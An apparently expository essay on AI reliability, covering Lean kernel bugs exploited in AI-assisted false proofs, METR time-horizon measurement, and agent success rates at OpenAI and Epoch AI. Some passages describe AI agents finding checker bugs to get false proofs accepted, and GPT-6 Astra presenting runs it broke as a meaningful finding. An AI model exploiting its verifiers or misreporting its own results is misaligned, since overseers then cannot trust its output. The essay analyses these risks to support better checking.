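In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an incorrect Lean disproof, written with AI help, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Lean's kernel failed to check some parts of a complicated kind of definition, so it could accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. Another researcher reduced the bug to a short example on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report.

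Nanoda had accepted the false proof too. Lawrence Paulson, a creator of the rival system Isabelle, concluded in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that second checkers have a poor record. He knows of no case in which one caught an error that the main kernel had missed, and adds that Isabelle has had such bugs too. De Moura replies that nanoda failed because of an unrelated bug, which its developer had already fixed, and that Kumar had used a week-old copy. The second checker therefore still made the attack harder, because fooling both checkers took two separate bugs. But a model that can search for one bug can also search for another, so the usual assumption that checkers fail independently is less reliable for deliberate attacks than for accidental errors.

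A second false proof, this time of Fermat's Last Theorem, didn't involve the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security firm Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's logical definition and its compiled code gave different results for a piece of text at an extremely distant position, and the proof derived a contradiction from the two results. It also needed an extra axiom that tells Lean to trust compiled code, so checking the list of axioms would reveal the problem. Lean's developers fixed a memory fault within about three hours and the remaining problems within five days.

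By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) says that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. The proof doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, so Breitner also made a version in another language with a different compiler.

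In November, mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked. That is reassuring about the proofs so far, but it is still worth running several up-to-date kernels on any result that matters, since this takes little effort.

### Verified software

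The same method works for programs. Programmers write a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and then prove that the program always does it. The proof covers every possible input, including cases that no one thought to test. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, Lorica (2026) interviews de Moura about extending this to a whole stack of software, with AI writing both the code and the proofs.

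Specifications go wrong in the same ways as theorems. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and it may need to limit the running time.

Sorting routines, compilers, encryption routines and computer chips are good candidates for proof because engineers can say exactly what counts as correct. Ana's leave program is a borderline case. Proving that it follows the three formulas would be easy, but someone in HR would still have to decide whether the formulas match the handbook. A legal brief or a summary of the week's emails has no specification precise enough for a proof.

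The work required to write a specification depends mostly on how many of the necessary definitions already exist. Fermat's Last Theorem could be stated in one line because Mathlib already contained all of them. A draft of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 new lines just to state it. At 100 lines an hour, a mathematician could read the 5,600 lines of definitions behind the finite groups theorem in about 56 hours. Reading all 43.1 million lines of the project at that speed would take more than 200 working years.

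Proofs about software need continuing maintenance, because they have to change when the programs change. Even the Fermat proof, whose theorem stayed the same, needed changes to 26% of its proof files when it was moved to a newer version of Lean and Mathlib. Agents can do most of these repairs, and the kernel will check them. If the specification changes too, a person has to read it again.

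## How fast reliability improves

A firm that uses a language model on its own documents has less reason to build checks if newer models will soon make far fewer mistakes. METR's well-known record of AI progress measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, which is slightly different from how fast mistakes disappear.

### How METR measures progress

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

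1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. An agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the attempts. People review any run that looks like cheating.
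3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The agent's 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Its 80% horizon, which is shorter, is the length at which the curve crosses 80%.

The curve is logistic. If p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task, METR assumes that

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each doubling of the task's length lowers it by β, so a small β means the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

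A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than that on the tasks they complete. The people METR pays are new to each project, so two hours is the time a new hire would need, and someone who knew the project might need much less.

METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. By the same logic, the year-end leave list for 100 employees is a two-minute task done 100 times, and a model with a time horizon of a week could still get an entry wrong.

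### From two hours to a working week

In August 2025, METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. By March 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives that estimate a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

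METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

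The pace depends on the period and the tasks measured. On the task set METR revised in January 2026, models' time horizon doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days for models since 2023, and every 89 days for those since 2024. The revision raised METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214.

The 80% horizon has grown at nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon, and METR expects the same of horizons at higher success rates. At any given time, though, the 80% horizon is several times shorter than the 50% horizon.

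Progress is harder to establish on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

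Training probably explains part of the difference. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good results, which works well when a program can score them immediately. It is much harder to use when it takes months to find out whether a choice, such as a new research direction, was good.

### What the hours mean

The main statistical critiques accept that horizons have grown roughly exponentially. They are about how much meaning to give the hours.

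METR treats the length of each task as exact, although the figure often comes from a few people. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks estimated at eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed would raise them by 28–47%.

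At the current pace, a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress, so even a large error in the hours has little effect on when a model will reach a given level. An error in the doubling time would matter more, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one possible cause of such an error. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons are growing faster than the chart shows.

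In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on unseen tasks. The curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes because these tasks are about equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that every measure of AI capability has this problem, since none has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement.

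The flat stretch is a problem for studying reliability because horizons at high success rates tend to fall inside it. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. If 3-minute tasks are nearly as hard for models as 25-minute ones, a slightly weaker model could have an 80% horizon of 3 minutes.

### From 50% to 99%

To get from a 50% horizon to a higher success rate, one needs to assume something about how failures happen. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in 2025, in which failure is equally likely at every moment of a task. The chance of success then halves with every additional H hours, just as a radioactive substance decays:

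p = 2^(−t/H).

Here H is the 50% horizon. The longest task with a success rate of p is

t = H log₂(1/p).

The 80% horizon is 0.32H, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145H, or about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

Under this model, adding a nine of reliability, for example going from 99% to 99.9% on tasks of a fixed length, takes about a year. When failures are rare, their probability is about 0.69t/H, so cutting it tenfold requires a horizon ten times as long. That takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings at 3.6 months each. If doubling slowed to the older seven-month pace, each nine would take almost two years.

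GPT-5 doesn't fit the constant-failure-rate model particularly well. Given its 50% horizon of 137 minutes, a constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, or 32% of the 50% horizon, but METR estimated 25 minutes, or 18%. A logistic curve through GPT-5's two points puts its 99% horizon at about 30 seconds, compared with two minutes under a constant failure rate. The evidence against a constant rate is weak, since METR's 95% interval for the 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes.

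The choice of curve matters just as much for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly a working week. The last column shows the results if success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5.

| Success rate | Horizon if failure is equally likely at every moment | Horizon on a logistic curve with GPT-5's slope |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 7 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 2.7 hours |
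| 99% | 35 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 30 seconds |

On the logistic curve, adding a nine takes 4.1 doublings, or about 15 months.

The last two rows of the table are extrapolations well beyond the data. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would distort the result. Showing 99% success at a single task length with 95% confidence takes about 300 tasks without a failure, more than the 228 tasks of all lengths in the January set.

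Ord's model also ignores differences between tasks of the same length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on all six attempts at about a third of the tasks, failed all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance on every attempt, all six would have ended the same way on only 3% of the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set, where a model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts had been independent.

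A 50% horizon mostly reflects the share of tasks a model can do, rather than how often it makes mistakes on those tasks. A firm that uses a model for one kind of question could get much better or worse results than the curve predicts. It can find out only by testing the model on its own questions.

### What happens at work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that scores the result, which most work doesn't. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measured how often coding agents finished tasks that the company's own researchers gave them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the results for tasks completed without anyone stepping in:

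| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains for seven months, though part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success rates also varied greatly by task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

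The figures provide another test of the constant-failure model, in which failure is equally likely at every moment. Under that model, the success rate on tasks twice as long would be the square of the original rate. For October, the model would have predicted 21% on the longer tasks (the square of 46%), but the actual rate was 35%. For March, it would have predicted 5%, but the actual rate was 13%. Success therefore falls more slowly with length than the model predicts, as it did for GPT-5. It also rises more slowly as tasks get shorter, so 99% reliability would require shorter tasks than the model predicts.

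*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's data and similar figures from Google to argue that benchmarks are badly misleading. For models that METR hadn't tested, Naam estimated horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. At 80% success, the estimated benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI, compared with more than six hours estimated from the benchmarks.

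OpenAI's two length bands roughly support the 12-minute figure. If typical tasks in the bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through the March success rates crosses 50% at 50 minutes and 80% at 13 minutes. The October curve crosses them at 2.2 hours and about 16 minutes. On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam also found that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

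The estimate for 80% is shaky, because neither band had a success rate near 80%, and rounding in the published percentages could change the estimate by about a third. But if the result is right, OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

Naam's article responds to three objections, one of which is that the index may estimate horizons poorly. The index probably isn't far off in this case, since METR's figure of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra implies an 80% horizon of 7 to 13 hours, close to Naam's benchmark estimate.

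The factor of 33 compares benchmark and internal results for matching models, so it isn't affected by the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. That objection is relevant to a different comparison in the article, in which the estimated horizon of the best model from any company is 133 times OpenAI's internal one.

The third objection is that some of the tasks people give agents are impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks a password or the researcher drops the idea halfway. If 19.5% of tasks were impossible, the agent would have to succeed at 99.4% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a constant failure rate, that alone would shorten the 80% horizon about 36-fold, slightly more than the gap Naam found at OpenAI. But it would shorten the 50% horizon by only about a third, from 40 hours to 27, and OpenAI's agents already succeeded less than half the time on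 tasks of two to four hours. Impossible tasks can therefore explain much of the gap at 80% but little of the gap at 50%.

The two sets of hours also aren't directly comparable, because METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know theirs well. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours might take METR's contractors a day or more. The real gap is therefore smaller than Naam's ratios suggest, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. The best way to find out would be to have METR's contractors do a sample of the tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to agents.

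### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI graded models on its own everyday work, such as planning research and designing graphics, by the standards it applies to its staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work at that level.

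One mistake shows why a person had to read the results. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities.

In November Epoch tested six newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, met the employee standard on any task.

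The share of requirements met can make a model look further from being useful than it is. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently. If it has a 65% chance of meeting each requirement, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% per requirement, that rises to 60%, and at 99% it rises to 90%. Acceptable work can therefore go from rare to normal within a few model releases. This has already happened with basic charts. Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

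### Will rapid progress make these systems reliable?

The argument for waiting is that models are improving so fast that systems built on them will soon be reliable. It needs all of these premises:

1. The length of task that models can complete will keep doubling every few months.
2. Improvement at 50% success brings similar improvement at 99% or 99.9%.
3. The improvement reaches the failures that matter for the system.
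4. Checks keep up with the amount of work there is to check.
5. People keep giving the system the same tasks.

The first premise will probably hold for the next year or so. Horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, and AI may now be speeding up its own development. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. The estimate didn't come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

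The second premise is much weaker. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon has kept pace with the 50% horizon, but nobody has measured a trend at 99%. OpenAI's in-house figures suggest that even the 80% horizon can diverge from the 50% horizon. Rabanser and colleagues also found that reliability on customer service tasks improved much less than accuracy.

#### Which failures improve

Suppose an HR assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong: 4% because the model misreads the handbook and 1% because the handbook is out of date. If the model's own errors fall tenfold in a year, the total falls to 1.4%. After another tenfold improvement it is still 1.04%, and almost all the remaining errors come from the outdated handbook. A better model might notice that a page contradicts a more recent email, but only if it has access to the email.

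A program can often score answers about a bounded set of facts, which helps with training. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic scoring makes training easy, and cautioned that other work might not have sped up as much. Finding a date in a personnel file is also easy to score, so developers can generate a million such questions with known answers and train on them. Deciding what a vaguely worded rule means for an unusual employee is closer to the judgment tasks on which METR found models weak. I therefore expect models to become reliable at simple lookups well before they become reliable at interpreting vague rules.

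#### Whether checks keep up

At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, an elevenfold increase. A researcher who spent two hours a day reviewing the output would have about 21 minutes for each agent workday. If work grows elevenfold while errors per unit of work fall tenfold, the reviewer receives slightly more errors than before, and they are harder to find because they are spread through much more good work.

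OpenAI published a set of mathematics papers on 6 October. The next day it revised fourteen of them and withdrew three others, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. A proof assistant's kernel can catch such errors in as many formal proofs as agents produce, but a manuscript in ordinary prose needs a reader to check it.

Models can do some of that reading, and they will get better at it. But checking research often takes the same judgment as doing it, and models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A firm can't assume that next year's model will judge its own answers well just because those answers have improved.

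#### Whether the tasks stay the same

Under the constant-failure model, the chance of failure depends only on t/H, the length of the task divided by the 50% horizon. If people hand over tasks twice as long each time the horizon doubles, the failure rate stays the same. In OpenAI's figures, success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. A researcher who moved from those tasks to four-to-eight-hour ones over the same period saw success rise only to 35%, losing almost half of the gain.

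OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes a shift from short exchanges to long delegated tasks. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers' agents were succeeding more often even as their work grew more complex. But those success figures left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI, and Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

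Delegating tasks that an agent usually fails can still save time. Suppose a task takes a researcher six hours, handing it over and checking the result takes half an hour, and the agent succeeds 35% of the time. The researcher saves 0.35 × 6 − 0.5, or 1.6 hours on average, and would break even at a success rate of about 8%. Researchers in this position have little reason to wait for a 99% success rate. They will keep moving to longer tasks, and the failure rate they see may stay high through several generations of models.

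That calculation works only if the researcher can recognise a failure in half an hour. When an employee asks about leave and acts on the answer, nobody checks it, and an error may go unnoticed until payday. But the question remains a task of about two minutes whichever model answers it, so a better model should make fewer mistakes on it. The office may then start asking the model more complicated questions, such as how a period of sick leave affects probation, and the error rate could rise again.
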